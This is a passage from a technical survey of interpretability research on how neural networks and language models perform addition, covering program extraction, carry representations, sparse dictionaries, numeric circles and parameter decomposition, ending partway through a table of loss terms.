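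MIPS then runs the network on many examples and collects the hidden states. If they form 2, 4, 8 or some other power of two clusters, a Boolean autoencoder assigns each cluster a string of bits. If they lie on a regular grid, an integer autoencoder assigns each point whole numbers. For example, the gaps between 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all multiples of 1.5, so these points stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5, each multiplied by 1.5 and shifted by 0.2. (These autoencoders have little in common with sparse autoencoders beyond the name.)

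Once the states are bits or integers, f and g become lookup tables, and MIPS searches for the shortest formula that reproduces each one. For bits, it can always build a formula from "and", "or" and "not", and when the order of the inputs doesn't matter, it also tries formulas based on how many of them are 1. For integers, it tries a linear formula and then tries formulas of up to six symbols. Finally, it inserts the formulas into a template for a Python loop.

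### The four clusters in binary addition

In the binary addition network, about 10,000 hidden states formed four tight clusters at the corners of a parallelogram. A binary column contains two input bits and possibly a carry, so its total is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and there is one cluster for each total. MIPS doesn't know this. If we call the clusters P, Q, R and S, the lookup table contains only the following:

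| Current cluster | Next cluster if both bits are 0 | Next cluster if one bit is 1 | Next cluster if both bits are 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (total 0) | P | Q | R | 0 |
| Q (total 1) | P | Q | R | 1 |
| R (total 2) | Q | R | S | 0 |
| S (total 3) | Q | R | S | 1 |

The totals in brackets are only there to help the reader. Even without them, the table shows that P and Q always lead to the same next cluster, and so do R and S. The past therefore affects the future only through which pair the network is in, and this corresponds to whether there is a carry.

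MIPS gives each cluster a two-bit label and tries all 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways of doing so, instead of looking for such pairs. Each bit of the label splits the four clusters into two pairs, which can be done in only three ways. Separating PR from QS gives the output bit, separating PQ from RS gives the carry, and separating PS from QR shows whether the output bit and the carry differ. A labelling uses two of these three splits, in either order, with either side of each split marked 1. In 8 of the 24 labellings, neither bit is the carry.

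MIPS chooses the labelling that gives the shortest program. Suppose one bit is the carry and the other is the "differ" bit. The "differ" bit is 1 when the column total is 1 or 2, which takes two comparisons to write, and the program then needs a further step to get the output. If the bits are the output and the carry, the rules are shorter. With input bits s and t and old carry c:

- The output is 1 when an odd number of s, t and c are 1, so output = s XOR t XOR c.
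- The new carry is 1 when at least two of them are 1, so new carry = 1 if s + t + c > 1, and 0 otherwise. This is the majority of the three bits.

To add 0011 and 0101 (3 + 5), the network reads the bits from right to left. Including carries, the column totals are 2, 2, 2 and 1, so the hidden state visits R, R, R and Q. The outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1, which gives 1000, or 8. The carry from the units passes through the next two columns.

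Engineers call this procedure a ripple-carry adder. No one gave MIPS a label for the carry, whereas Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, located the carries in a recurrent network for 4-bit addition by starting from a written-out model of the algorithm. But MIPS does rely on human choices to feed in the lowest digits first and to prefer small networks and short formulas. The preference for short formulas, given the operations available to MIPS, singles out the carry as one of the two bits, which the clusters alone don't do.

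Michaud and colleagues also translated the program into Dafny, a language with built-in proof checking, and proved it correct for every pair of 10-bit numbers, ignoring any carry out of the top column. This proof is about the program, and only its perfect test score connects the network to it. By contrast, *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) gives a proof about a network itself. A search for the most compact network that fits the sums of all 400 pairs of numbers up to 20 found an RNN that adds binary numbers of any length. One unit computes the column total, and another halves it and rounds down to get the carry. The output is the total minus twice the carry.

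### Why a serial adder must keep the carry

Suppose two additions have reached the same column, one with an incoming carry and one without, and the next two input bits are 0 and 0 in both. The correct output bit is 1 with the carry and 0 without it. If the hidden states were the same, the network would output the same bit for both additions and get one wrong, so a network that adds correctly must have different hidden states in the two cases. This holds for any network that reads digits from the lowest column up, writes each answer digit as it goes and remembers earlier columns only through its hidden state.

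The argument shows that the network needs at least two states. MIPS found four because its networks compute the output from the hidden state alone, so the state must also record the output bit. *Separation of Memory and Processing in Dual Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes both cases. In an ordinary RNN trained on binary addition, one neuron learned the carry, another kept the carry from the previous step, and a third acted as an XOR gate. When an extra layer could combine the hidden state with the current input, the recurrent layer stored only the carry. In base B, a column total takes one of 2B values, so an ordinary RNN needs 2B states (20 for decimal addition), while an RNN with the extra layer needs only two in any base.

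A method that fails to find a carry in a correct serial adder has missed something that must be there, because any network that adds correctly one digit at a time has to distinguish carry from no carry. For the same reason, finding the carry is a fair pass for the method, but it doesn't show that the network learned carrying instead of some other way of adding.

The argument does leave open how the network stores the carry. A network could keep a single running number r, and at each column halve it and add the two new bits:

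r ← r/2 + s + t

The whole-number part of r is always the column total, so the carry is 1 whenever r is 2 or more. But r also depends on every earlier column, and its possible values spread out between 0 and 4 instead of gathering at four points. This network would add correctly, but clustering would not find four tight groups. The tight clusters in the trained network are therefore a real finding, because correct addition doesn't require them. Noise during training probably helps produce them, since it would cause errors in a network that relies on tiny differences in r.

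### What MIPS solved and what it missed

MIPS solved 32 of the benchmark's 62 tasks, meaning that its program got every test example right. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's leading model in January 2024, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not, including binary addition. The comparison is now dated, and it was uneven because GPT-4 Turbo saw one short example from each task and had three attempts, while MIPS trained each network for at least 10,000 steps on batches of 4,096 examples. Michaud and colleagues wanted to know only whether the two approaches complement each other.

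MIPS succeeded mostly on the easier kinds of task. According to the journal version's list of which part of MIPS was responsible for each success, it solved 17 of the 18 tasks that needed a linear formula, 10 of the 15 that needed a formula on bits, and 5 of the 27 that needed the search through integer formulas. It was not expected to solve the remaining two tasks.

Six of the tasks were addition, in bases 2 to 7, and MIPS solved only base 2. For every base, it had found a network with a two-number hidden state that got a full test batch right. Those networks must have kept track of the carry, for the reason above, so MIPS failed to extract it. Michaud and colleagues do not give a cause for each base. In general, they attribute failures to noisy hidden states, which put wrong entries in the lookup table, and to networks that compute with continuous values. The formula search may also have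 been too narrow. Addition in base 3 produces six column totals, which is not a power of two, so MIPS used its integer methods. The natural formula for the answer digit, (s + t + c) mod 3, takes seven symbols, one more than the search allowed.

Even for bits, the method cannot go far, because the number of labellings grows explosively. With b bits there are 2ᵇ clusters and (2ᵇ)! ways to label them:

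| Bits | Clusters | Labellings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 | 40,320 |
| 4 | 16 | about 2 × 10¹³ |

Trying every labelling is easy for two bits but impractical for four. A better search could skip some labellings, for example by using the parallelogram shape, but Michaud and colleagues found that larger sets of clusters sometimes look irregular.

### Extracting programs since MIPS

Some later work makes clustering more reliable. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, point out that these methods assume hidden states with similar meanings lie close together. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) makes a weaker assumption. It treats every hidden state as a separate state and merges two only when they coincide, which is safe because identical hidden states produce the same outputs for all future inputs.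 The task was streaming parity, which means tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd, and it requires only two states.

Ginn and colleagues applied clustering to tasks on real language data, such as forming plurals. When states in one cluster move to different clusters on the same input, their method trains a small classifier to split the cluster. For Cebuano word forms, the extracted machine was as accurate as a hand-built one, with 86.5% correct on new words, but it had 280 states and the hand-built machine had 30. The method did much worse at predicting pronunciation, with 20% correct for French. One reason is that the sound of a letter often depends on the letters after it. An RNN reading "cat" or "cent" from the left has seen only the c when it has to choose a sound. Addition from the highest digit down has the same problem, because a digit of the sum can depend on a carry from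 digits the network hasn't read yet.

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) extended program extraction to transformers. They designed a special transformer that keeps a list of separate numbers instead of one overlapping residual stream. Training gradually forces each attention head to copy a single number from a single position, and each small MLP reads only two numbers. The researchers then match each head to a known copying pattern and fit a formula to each MLP. Their method matched MIPS's perfect scores on most of the tasks the two shared, and it also handled tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object. On binary addition, though, their program was 99% accurate, against 100% for MIPS. They note that passing a state along a sequence may require more layers as the sequence gets longer, which is the same difficulty that a long carry cascade poses.

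Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translate small GPT-2-style transformers into RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. If they replace one rescaling step with a linear approximation, they can write the whole network as a RASP program that behaves identically, but the program grows exponentially with the number of layers. They then delete and simplify parts, accepting the result if its predictions match the network's on at least 90% of inputs. This often produced short, readable programs for tasks such as copying and counting brackets, but only when the network also worked on inputs longer than those it was trained on. That condition could rule out many arithmetic networks. Kruthoff's, for example, needed further training before they could add longer numbers.

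*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) uses a language model to write Python programs that replace attention heads, based on a summary of what each head does. A substantial fraction of the heads in large models can be replaced this way without much change in behaviour. But a language model is trained on many explanations of how to add, so for arithmetic it could get the idea of a carry from its training rather than from the head.

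These methods handle noisier data, continuous quantities and transformers, which MIPS did not. None of these results recovers the carry in decimal addition.

### Why transformers are different

The argument that a serial adder must keep the carry in its hidden state doesn't apply to a transformer, because attention heads can attend to the digits of earlier columns. A transformer can determine the carry into any column from the nearest lower column that does not total 9, without passing anything from one column to the next.

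Even a transformer that writes the units first can avoid storing a carry, because it can work out the carry from the digits already written. A column produced a carry if its answer digit is smaller than the sum of the two digits above it. In 555 + 448, the units digit of the answer is 3, which is less than 5 + 8, so the units column produced a carry. Zhang and colleagues gave their transformer access to its own earlier outputs on tasks that need memory, so it could have used a check like this.

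At each answer position, a transformer only has to get the answer digit right. That digit is 0 both for 9 + 0 with an incoming carry and for 0 + 0 without one, so the network doesn't have to distinguish the two cases. Researchers therefore learn more about a network's algorithm from finding a resolved carry in a transformer, as Quirke, Neo and Barez did, than from finding one in an RNN. In their transformers, there are three clusters for one column's own carry (carry, no carry and uncertain), while the serial machine has only two carry states.

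Clustering is also harder to apply to a transformer than to an RNN. An RNN has one hidden state per step, and the same f always acts on it, so a single table describes the whole computation. In a transformer, each layer and position can hold something different, and one activation can hold several quantities at once. Activations that store a digit sum and a resolved carry could form 20 clusters, and those that also store the next column's digit sum could form 200. Each carry value would then be spread over 100 clusters, and a researcher would need some way to tell which clusters share a carry value.

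## What do activation-level methods find when language models add?

A sparse dictionary writes each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. The carry could therefore have its own feature, whereas clustering needs a separate group for every combination of digit sum and carry. Researchers have trained such dictionaries on large language models and traced the features behind a sum. They found features for the last digits of the numbers and for the rough size of the answer, but none that they identified as the carry. Researchers who started from a hypothesis have described addition in terms of single neurons, digit positions or circles. Most of these accounts are compatible, partly because a model that writes its whole answer as one token often doesn't need a carry.

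### What the two kinds of dictionary optimise

An SAE turns an activation h into a long list of feature strengths z, most of them zero, and rebuilds h from that list:

z = ReLU(Wh + c) and ĥ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ

Each dᵢ is a direction of length 1. Training adjusts W, c, b and the directions to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes each active feature in proportion to its strength, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Some versions drop the second term and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

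A transcoder, as *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes it, has the same form but a different target. It receives the input x of an MLP block and has to predict the block's output:

z = ReLU(Wx + c) and ŷ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ, minimising ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

Each feature is then a small rule, with one direction that determines when it is active and another that it adds to the output.

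If an SAE had a feature that was active exactly when a column carries, we would know that the activation contains the carry in a simple form, but not which part of the network computed it or whether later layers use it. A transcoder feature does describe a computation, but it is the transcoder's own computation. The transcoder is a substitute for the MLP and may reach similar outputs in a different way.

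Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested how well a transcoder substitutes for an MLP by comparing how their outputs respond to small changes in the input. A transcoder for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, scored about 0.3 on a scale where 1 means an identical response. Nearly all of that came from features that closely copy a single neuron of the MLP, and the remaining features scored only about 0.05. They also trained transcoders twice from different random starting points. In a dictionary of about 256,000 features, about 20,400 had a close match in the second run, and 12,600 of these were copies of neurons. A feature that copies no neuron may therefore depend as much on the random start as on the network.

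In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When they replaced every MLP in an 18-layer test model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of a set of varied prompts. To study a single prompt, they added the transcoder's errors back in, held the attention patterns fixed, and drew a graph of which features influence which. The graph therefore shows what attention heads move from one token to another, but not why they attend where they do. This missing information is relevant to carries, because attention determines which column a carry goes to in the small networks studied by Kruthoff and by Quirke and colleagues.

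### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, completes "calc: 36+59=". To label the features, they plotted each one's activity at the "=" sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

The features form parallel paths. In one, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of last digits, much like an entry in an addition table. The pair feature then activates a feature for sums ending in 5. In the other paths, features for approximate values, such as a number near 36 and one near 60, lead to a feature for sums near 92. Together, the paths give 95.

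This method doesn't need a carry. If the estimate is off by less than 5, the sum is the only number less than 5 away from it that has the right last digit. For an estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5, the sum is 95, because 85 is 7 away.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the sign of a group of features and observing how the others changed. Reversing the "ends in 6" features suppressed the whole last-digit path but left the estimate of the sum mostly intact. The model then answered 98 with high confidence, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. Reversing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

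The addition-table feature for 6 and 9 also works outside written sums. For example, it is active when the model has to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When Anthropic's researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the feature's label is right, because nobody chose the feature with citations in mind.

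None of these interventions tests for a carry, because 6 + 9, 9 + 9 and 6 + 6 all total more than 10 and so all carry into the tens. A more informative test would replace the feature for 6 and 9 with one for, say, 1 and 3, and check whether the tens digit falls by one.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it gave the schoolbook explanation of adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They traced its answer in that conversation and found the same parallel paths as before. They think the model learned the two skills separately, learning to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while training directly shaped how it adds. The model's explanation matches none of the steps they found, but the graph leaves out attention and the researchers prune its weaker parts, so it does not prove that Haiku never carries.

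### Why a dictionary might leave out the carry

Ameisen and colleagues noticed that a transcoder feature cannot detect an exact sum in one step. If attention has simply copied information about both numbers to the "=" sign, a feature's input is one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. For any such feature f,

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

A feature that is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't represent "the sum is 5". The model needs an intermediate step, and the addition-table features provide it.

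The same limit does not prevent a single feature from detecting a carry in one step. If a feature adds the two units digits and subtracts 9, the result is positive exactly when the digits total 10 or more, which is when the column produces a carry.

The sparsity penalty is a likelier obstacle. Suppose a network stores the last digit of the units total along one of ten directions and the carry along an eleventh. A dictionary that copied this arrangement would have two features active on the 45% of digit pairs that carry. A dictionary with 100 features, one for each pair of digits, would have only one active at a time, and that feature would determine both the digit and the carry. The penalty increases with the number of active features, not the size of the dictionary, so it favours the second version. A dictionary could therefore lack a carry feature even if the network has a carry direction,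 so failing to find the feature is only weak evidence that the direction doesn't exist.

None of the dictionary studies described here was designed to look for a carry. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark does score SAE features on the carry, but it uses carry labels to choose the features.

### Neurons for ranges and remainders

A second line of work studies the neurons in MLP blocks. Nikankin and colleagues proposed that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which each neuron detects a simple pattern, such as a result between 200 and 290 or a result that leaves remainder 4 when divided by 5. No neuron solves the sum alone, but many together favour the right answer. These neurons resemble the features that Ameisen and colleagues found, whose plots of feature activity follow Nikankin and colleagues' plots of neurons.

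In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked whether the same neurons work when a problem appears as a sum, a word problem or Python code. They used three of Meta's Llama 3 models, whose vocabulary has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999. For each format, they ranked neurons by how much their activations affected the right answer, then kept the neurons that ranked highly in all three. In the largest model, Llama 3 8B, about 100 to 500 of these shared neurons per layer recovered nearly all of the late layers' contribution to addition and subtraction.

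They then took problems that the model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, while copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. The neurons also tended to keep their function across formats, although only 54% of the addition neurons received exactly the same set of labels in all three.

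Those labels come from a fixed list of patterns in the range, remainder, digits or exact value of an input number or the result, and the list has no entry for a carry. The result alone does not determine whether an addition carries, since 36 + 59 and 32 + 63 both give 95 but only the first carries. A neuron that detected carries might get a label that only partly fits, or none.

### A separate circuit for each digit

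In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 models three-digit addition problems without carries. They scored each neuron by how well its activation separated the possible digit pairs in the units, tens or hundreds column, and found three groups of neurons, one for each column.

To test the groups, they ran 347 + 231, which is 578, but replaced the units group's activations with those from 261 + 512, which is 773. If the group handles only the units, the answer should become 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps changed the answer to the predicted number in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the much larger Llama 3 70B, the rates were only 24%, 15% and 33.5%, but the probability still shifted mainly towards the predicted number.

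Baeumel and colleagues also used the method to study carries. They inserted the units activations from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 carries, into 347 + 231. The answer should become 582 if the units group also passed on the carry and 572 if it did not. The probability of 572 rose far more than that of 582. A similar swap in the tens did not pass a carry to the hundreds. They conclude that some other mechanism, which they did not identify, must handle the carry.

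They suggest that heuristic neurons are parts of these digit circuits. For instance, the units group included a neuron for even results, and the hundreds group included one for results from 900 to 999. This was a small, informal check of the highest-scoring neurons. Addition and subtraction shared few of their 100 top-scoring neurons per layer, about 19% in the units and 9% in the tens. In Quirke and colleagues' small mixed networks, however, subtraction reused much of the mechanism for addition.

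### Numbers on circles

The circles of modular addition also appear in large language models, where no one trained the network on remainders. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that language models store a number as a helix, a shape that combines a straight line with circles:

a → (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each period T places the number on a circle according to its remainder after division by T. The number 17, for example, sits at 7 on the circle for 10 and at 17 on the circle for 100. They argued that models add by rotating around these circles, as in the Clock algorithm. Like the modular networks, the models need more than one circle. Zhou and colleagues explained that the circles with smaller periods help separate neighbouring numbers, such as 16 and 17.

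In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) worked out how Llama 3.1 8B uses such circles, starting with questions such as "what is six months after August?" The model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14 and converts 14 to February, rather than rotating around the circle of twelve on which it stores months. To show this, the researchers inserted activations from the month question into an ordinary addition prompt, within the subspace that DAS had identified as holding the result. The model then answered 14, or sometimes 114. Counting both kinds of answer, swaps like this gave the expected sum in more than 60% of cases.

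The addition happens mostly in the MLP block of layer 18, in just 28 neurons, or 0.2% of the block. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in the block to zero cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. Two of the neurons handle whether the sum is odd or even, and removing only these two shifted probability to neighbouring answers.

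This method does not need to carry from the units to the tens. On the circle for 100, 36 is 0.36 of a turn and 59 is 0.59 of a turn, so their sum is 0.95 of a turn, or 95. The circle loses the carry into the hundreds, because 14 and 114 are the same point on it. That would produce the stray 114s, although Feucht and colleagues suggest only that the model never needs to represent the hundreds when it reasons about months.

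To steer the answer by moving the activations around the circles, the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their normal size, so other parts of the network probably contribute as well. The analysis also relied on prior knowledge at every stage. The researchers gave DAS the value to look for and trained probes to fit waves of chosen periods. In *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of the work took place, they write that they would not have found the mechanism without earlier work on circular number codes.

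### What a sparse dictionary does to a circle

A circle needs only two directions, one for the cosine and one for the sine, but a dictionary can be sparser if it splits the circle into more features. On the circle for 10, whole numbers occupy ten points. Feature strengths cannot be negative, so a dictionary that kept the two axes would need four features, one for each end of each axis, and two would be active for most numbers. With a separate feature for each of the ten points, only one is active at a time and the reconstruction is still exact. Using ten features also lowers the sparsity penalty. For a point halfway between two axes, the penalty is 1.41 units with the axis features and 1 unit with the point's own feature.

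The dictionary then contains ten features, such as "ends in 5" and "ends in 6", with no indication that they form a ring. The circle for 100 would split into features for overlapping arcs, each active for a range of nearby numbers. These are the two kinds of feature in Haiku's graph. Ameisen and colleagues describe their features as high- and low-precision versions of the circular method. They also found some features that waves do not describe, such as those for sums that start with 9. Nobody has shown that Haiku's last-digit features came from a circle. The same reasoning suggests that the carry in Satariyan and colleagues' multiplication networks, which has up to 31 values around a ring, would also split into many separate features.

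Shabalin and Piotrowski studied how transcoders divide up a known set of circles in the same layer of Llama 3.1 8B. To find the features for addition, they kept those that write into the subspace that Feucht and colleagues had found with DAS, a supervised method. In one transcoder, this selected 87 of 131,072 features, which covered the same periods as the 28 neurons. Removing all 87 cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. So the transcoder had learned parts of this mechanism without labels, but identifying them relied on DAS.

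Most of the 87 features were not new, since 63 closely match one of the neurons. Removing only these 63 cut accuracy to 75.2%. The other 24 match no single neuron well, and removing them alone had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider these 24 artefacts of incomplete training, but removing all 87 cut accuracy by 45 points more than removing the 63 alone. The 24 may instead be partial backups for the others, like the attention heads that compensated for one another in Quirke and colleagues' networks.

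Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests cross-layer transcoders on a task that others had already explained in OpenAI's GPT-2 Small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to complete the year with a later one, which requires comparing two numbers, as borrowing in subtraction does. Some of the transcoder's features promote large numbers, and others respond to odd and even numbers, which the earlier study had not described. But the transcoder split the comparison rule into special cases. The neurons identified in the earlier study adjust the cutoff for later years to match the starting year, whereas some of the transcoder's features promoted the same years whatever the starting year was. Another was active only when the last two digits of the starting year were from 06 to 14. The researchers had chosen the features from the single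 prompt with 1711, and they suspect that many similar features cover other ranges.

### Carries in longer sums

A model that writes one digit per token must account for the carry into each column when it writes that column's digit. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, as it added three ten-digit numbers. With three numbers, the carry into a column can be 0, 1 or 2.

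They took the final-layer activations from 10,000 problems when the model writes a middle digit, and mapped them in two dimensions with UMAP, which keeps similar points close together and needs no labels. The points formed ten clusters, one for each digit the model was about to write. Colouring the points by the true carry revealed three bands within each cluster.

The bands alone don't show that the model stores a carry. When the correct answer digit is 3, a carry of 0 means the column's own digits total 3, 13 or 23, a carry of 1 means 2, 12 or 22, and a carry of 2 means 1, 11 or 21. So within a cluster, colouring by the carry is the same as colouring by the last digit of the column's own total, and the bands could equally reflect that digit.

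Better evidence comes from a finer pattern involving what Wen and colleagues call the carry potential of a column. This is the total of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the total of the one after that divided by 100, and so on. The carry is this number rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens total 14 and the units total 11, so the potential at the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. Among points with the same column total, those with a potential of 0.9 lay closer to the next digit's cluster than those with 0.1. The model seems to represent how close a column is to receiving a carry, as well as whether it receives one.

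They propose that the model makes mistakes because it estimates the potential with some random error and then rounds down. If so, its wrong answers should be off by one and occur mostly when the potential is close to a whole number, which is the pattern they found.

The carry potential also explains why cascades are hard. In 555 + 448, the potential at the hundreds is 0.9 + 0.13 = 1.03, while in 555 + 444 it is 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99. One column further left, the potentials are 1.003 and 0.999, so the gap shrinks about tenfold with each extra column in a cascade. The running number r described earlier for recurrent networks works the same way, since half of r is the carry potential in binary. A sparse dictionary would probably divide such a scale into ranges instead of returning one feature for "carry".

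UMAP found the clusters without labels, but Wen and colleagues needed the column totals and true carries to interpret them, and they trained probes on labelled values. The map shows what information the activations contain, but not whether the model uses it.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested whether a carry can be changed inside Olmo 3 7B as it writes out its reasoning while adding numbers of up to six digits. Probes could read the carries from the model's activations. Dalton then used DAS to swap one column's incoming carry between problems chosen so that only that column's digit should change. On 64 new pairs, the model gave exactly the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases at an early stage of its fine-tuning and 12.5% in the final version. Replacing whole activations in one late layer never produced the predicted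 answer.

In Quirke and colleagues' small networks, similar swaps changed exactly the right digit. Dalton's failure might mean that Olmo spreads the carry over many places or stores it in a curved form, but he may also have swapped at the wrong layers or tokens. He notes that no earlier study of a language model had changed a digit and correctly updated the resulting carry without altering the other digits.

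### Do these accounts conflict?

The studies used different models and kinds of sum, and different amounts of guidance:

| Study | Model and task | Steps without labels or a hypothesis | Steps with labels or a hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, two-digit sums | Training the dictionary, tracing influences on the answer | Choosing sums to plot, naming and grouping features |
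| Naganna and colleagues | Llama 3 models, sums in three formats | None | Ranking neurons by effect on the right answer, matching them to listed patterns |
| Baeumel and colleagues | Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2, three-digit sums | None | Scoring neurons by digit pair, swapping one digit's group |
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, sums and calendar questions | None | DAS, probes for waves of chosen periods |
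| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Llama 3.1 8B, sums | Training the transcoders | Selecting features with the DAS subspace |
| Wen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, three ten-digit numbers | Mapping activations with UMAP | Colouring by carry and column total, probes |
| Dalton | Olmo 3 7B, sums of up to six digits | None | Probes, DAS and swaps for the carry |

Some of the differences come from how the models split numbers into tokens. Llama 3 writes a three-digit answer as one token, so it must compute all the digits at once and can combine an estimate with an exact last digit. Gemma 2 writes one digit at a time. When Baeumel and colleagues examined it just before it wrote the hundreds digit, they found a large group of neurons for the hundreds, a smaller, short-lived one for the tens, and none for the units. They suggest that the tens group checks for a carry, which would mean that the model looks only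 one column ahead. Quirke and Barez's one-layer network was similarly limited to looking a few columns ahead.

The two studies also report very different numbers of neurons, but they count different things. Baeumel and colleagues assign on average 60% of the neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B to one of the digit groups, counting every neuron whose activity varies with a digit, whether or not it affects the answer. Feucht and colleagues need only 28 neurons in a closely related model, counting only those that write to a subspace already known to determine the answer.

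Heuristic neurons and circles are mostly two descriptions of the same thing. A neuron that activates whenever the result has remainder 4 after division by 5 has period 5, and in Llama 3.1 8B the outputs of such neurons add up to a position on a circle.

Digit circuits and circles make different predictions, because a position on the circle for 100 depends on the tens and units together. Suppose a model is computing 347 + 231 = 578 and only the last digit is changed to 2. If the tens have their own circuit, the answer should be 572. If the model instead picks the number ending in 2 that is nearest to its position on the large circle, the answer should be 582, which is 4 away from 578, while 572 is 6 away. The predictions differ only when the old and new last digits are more than 5 apart, and Baeumel and colleagues' averages mix these pairs with others. Analysing the two kinds of pair separately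 would show which account fits Llama better. The 582 would also be easy to mistake for a carry, since a network would give the same answer if the units group had passed a one to the tens.

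## How can an unsupervised objective split a network's weights into mechanisms?

Parameter decomposition splits up a network's existing weights, whereas a transcoder imitates a layer with new ones. To check which pieces matter on an input, training removes the others and compares the outputs with and without them. The method has recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models. It has also worked, less exactly, on a small language model, but it takes a lot of compute and is sensitive to its settings.

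### Splitting one weight matrix

A weight matrix W turns an activation x into an output Wx. The simplest kind of matrix has rank one, which means that it reads one number from the input and writes that number along one direction. If V is the direction it reads and U the direction it writes, the output is U(V·x). With V = (1, 1) and U = (0, 2), for example, the input (3, 4) gives V·x = 7 and the output (0, 14). Parameter decomposition writes the whole matrix as a sum of such pieces, called subcomponents, plus a remainder Δ:

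W = Σ UᵢVᵢᵀ + Δ

The sum can have more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. Networks often store more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. A method limited to one subcomponent per dimension could not separate these features.

Many different sets of pieces add up to the same weight matrix, just as 10 is both 4 + 6 and 3 + 7. The training objective selects among them by testing which pieces the network needs on each input.

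### Which pieces does an input need?

A second network, the causal importance function, takes activations from the original network and outputs a number gᵢ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent at each token. This number is the predicted fraction of the subcomponent that must be kept to leave the original network's output unchanged. At 0, the function predicts that any or all of the subcomponent can be removed, at 0.95 that up to 5% can be, and at 1 that none can be.

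To test these predictions, training multiplies each subcomponent by a mask mᵢ between gᵢ and 1:

mᵢ = gᵢ + (1 − gᵢ)rᵢ, with rᵢ anywhere from 0 to 1

W′ = Σ mᵢUᵢVᵢᵀ + m_Δ Δ

The remainder always has importance 0, so its mask can take any value. If three subcomponents have importances of 1, 0 and 0.4, masks of 1, 0.7 and 0.5 fit the rule, and so do 1, 0 and 1. Masks of 1, 0 and 0.2 don't, because the third mask is below that subcomponent's importance of 0.4. The network with weights W′ has to give nearly the same output as the original under every set of masks that fits.

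This is a stricter test than removing all the unneeded pieces at once. Suppose one piece raises the score of an answer by 3 and another lowers it by 3. A test that always removed them together would count both as unimportant. Removing only one changes the output, so the stricter test counts both as important.

The stricter test also excludes decompositions that explain nothing. For a network that adds two-digit numbers, we could make up a set of weights for each of the 10,000 possible questions that gives the network's output on that question, then add one last piece to bring the total to the original weights. Each question would need only one piece, and we could do all this without examining how the network adds. This decomposition fails as soon as the masks turn on pieces that belong to other questions, because those pieces interfere with the answer. Bushnaq and colleagues use a general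 version of this example to justify the masks.

### The five loss terms

The latest full version of the method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), minimises a weighted sum of five terms. In the table, f(x; W) is the network's output on input x with weights W. D is the KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ and is 0 when they are identical.

| Term | Formula | What could happen without it |
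|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the weights | ‖Δ‖² | The subcomponents need not account for the network's own weights |
| Random masks | D(f(x; W), f(x; W′)) for random rᵢ | Pieces could work only when all the others are off |
| Adversarial masks | The largest D(f(x; W), f(x; W′)) that a search over the rᵢ finds | Rare but damaging combinations could go unnoticed |
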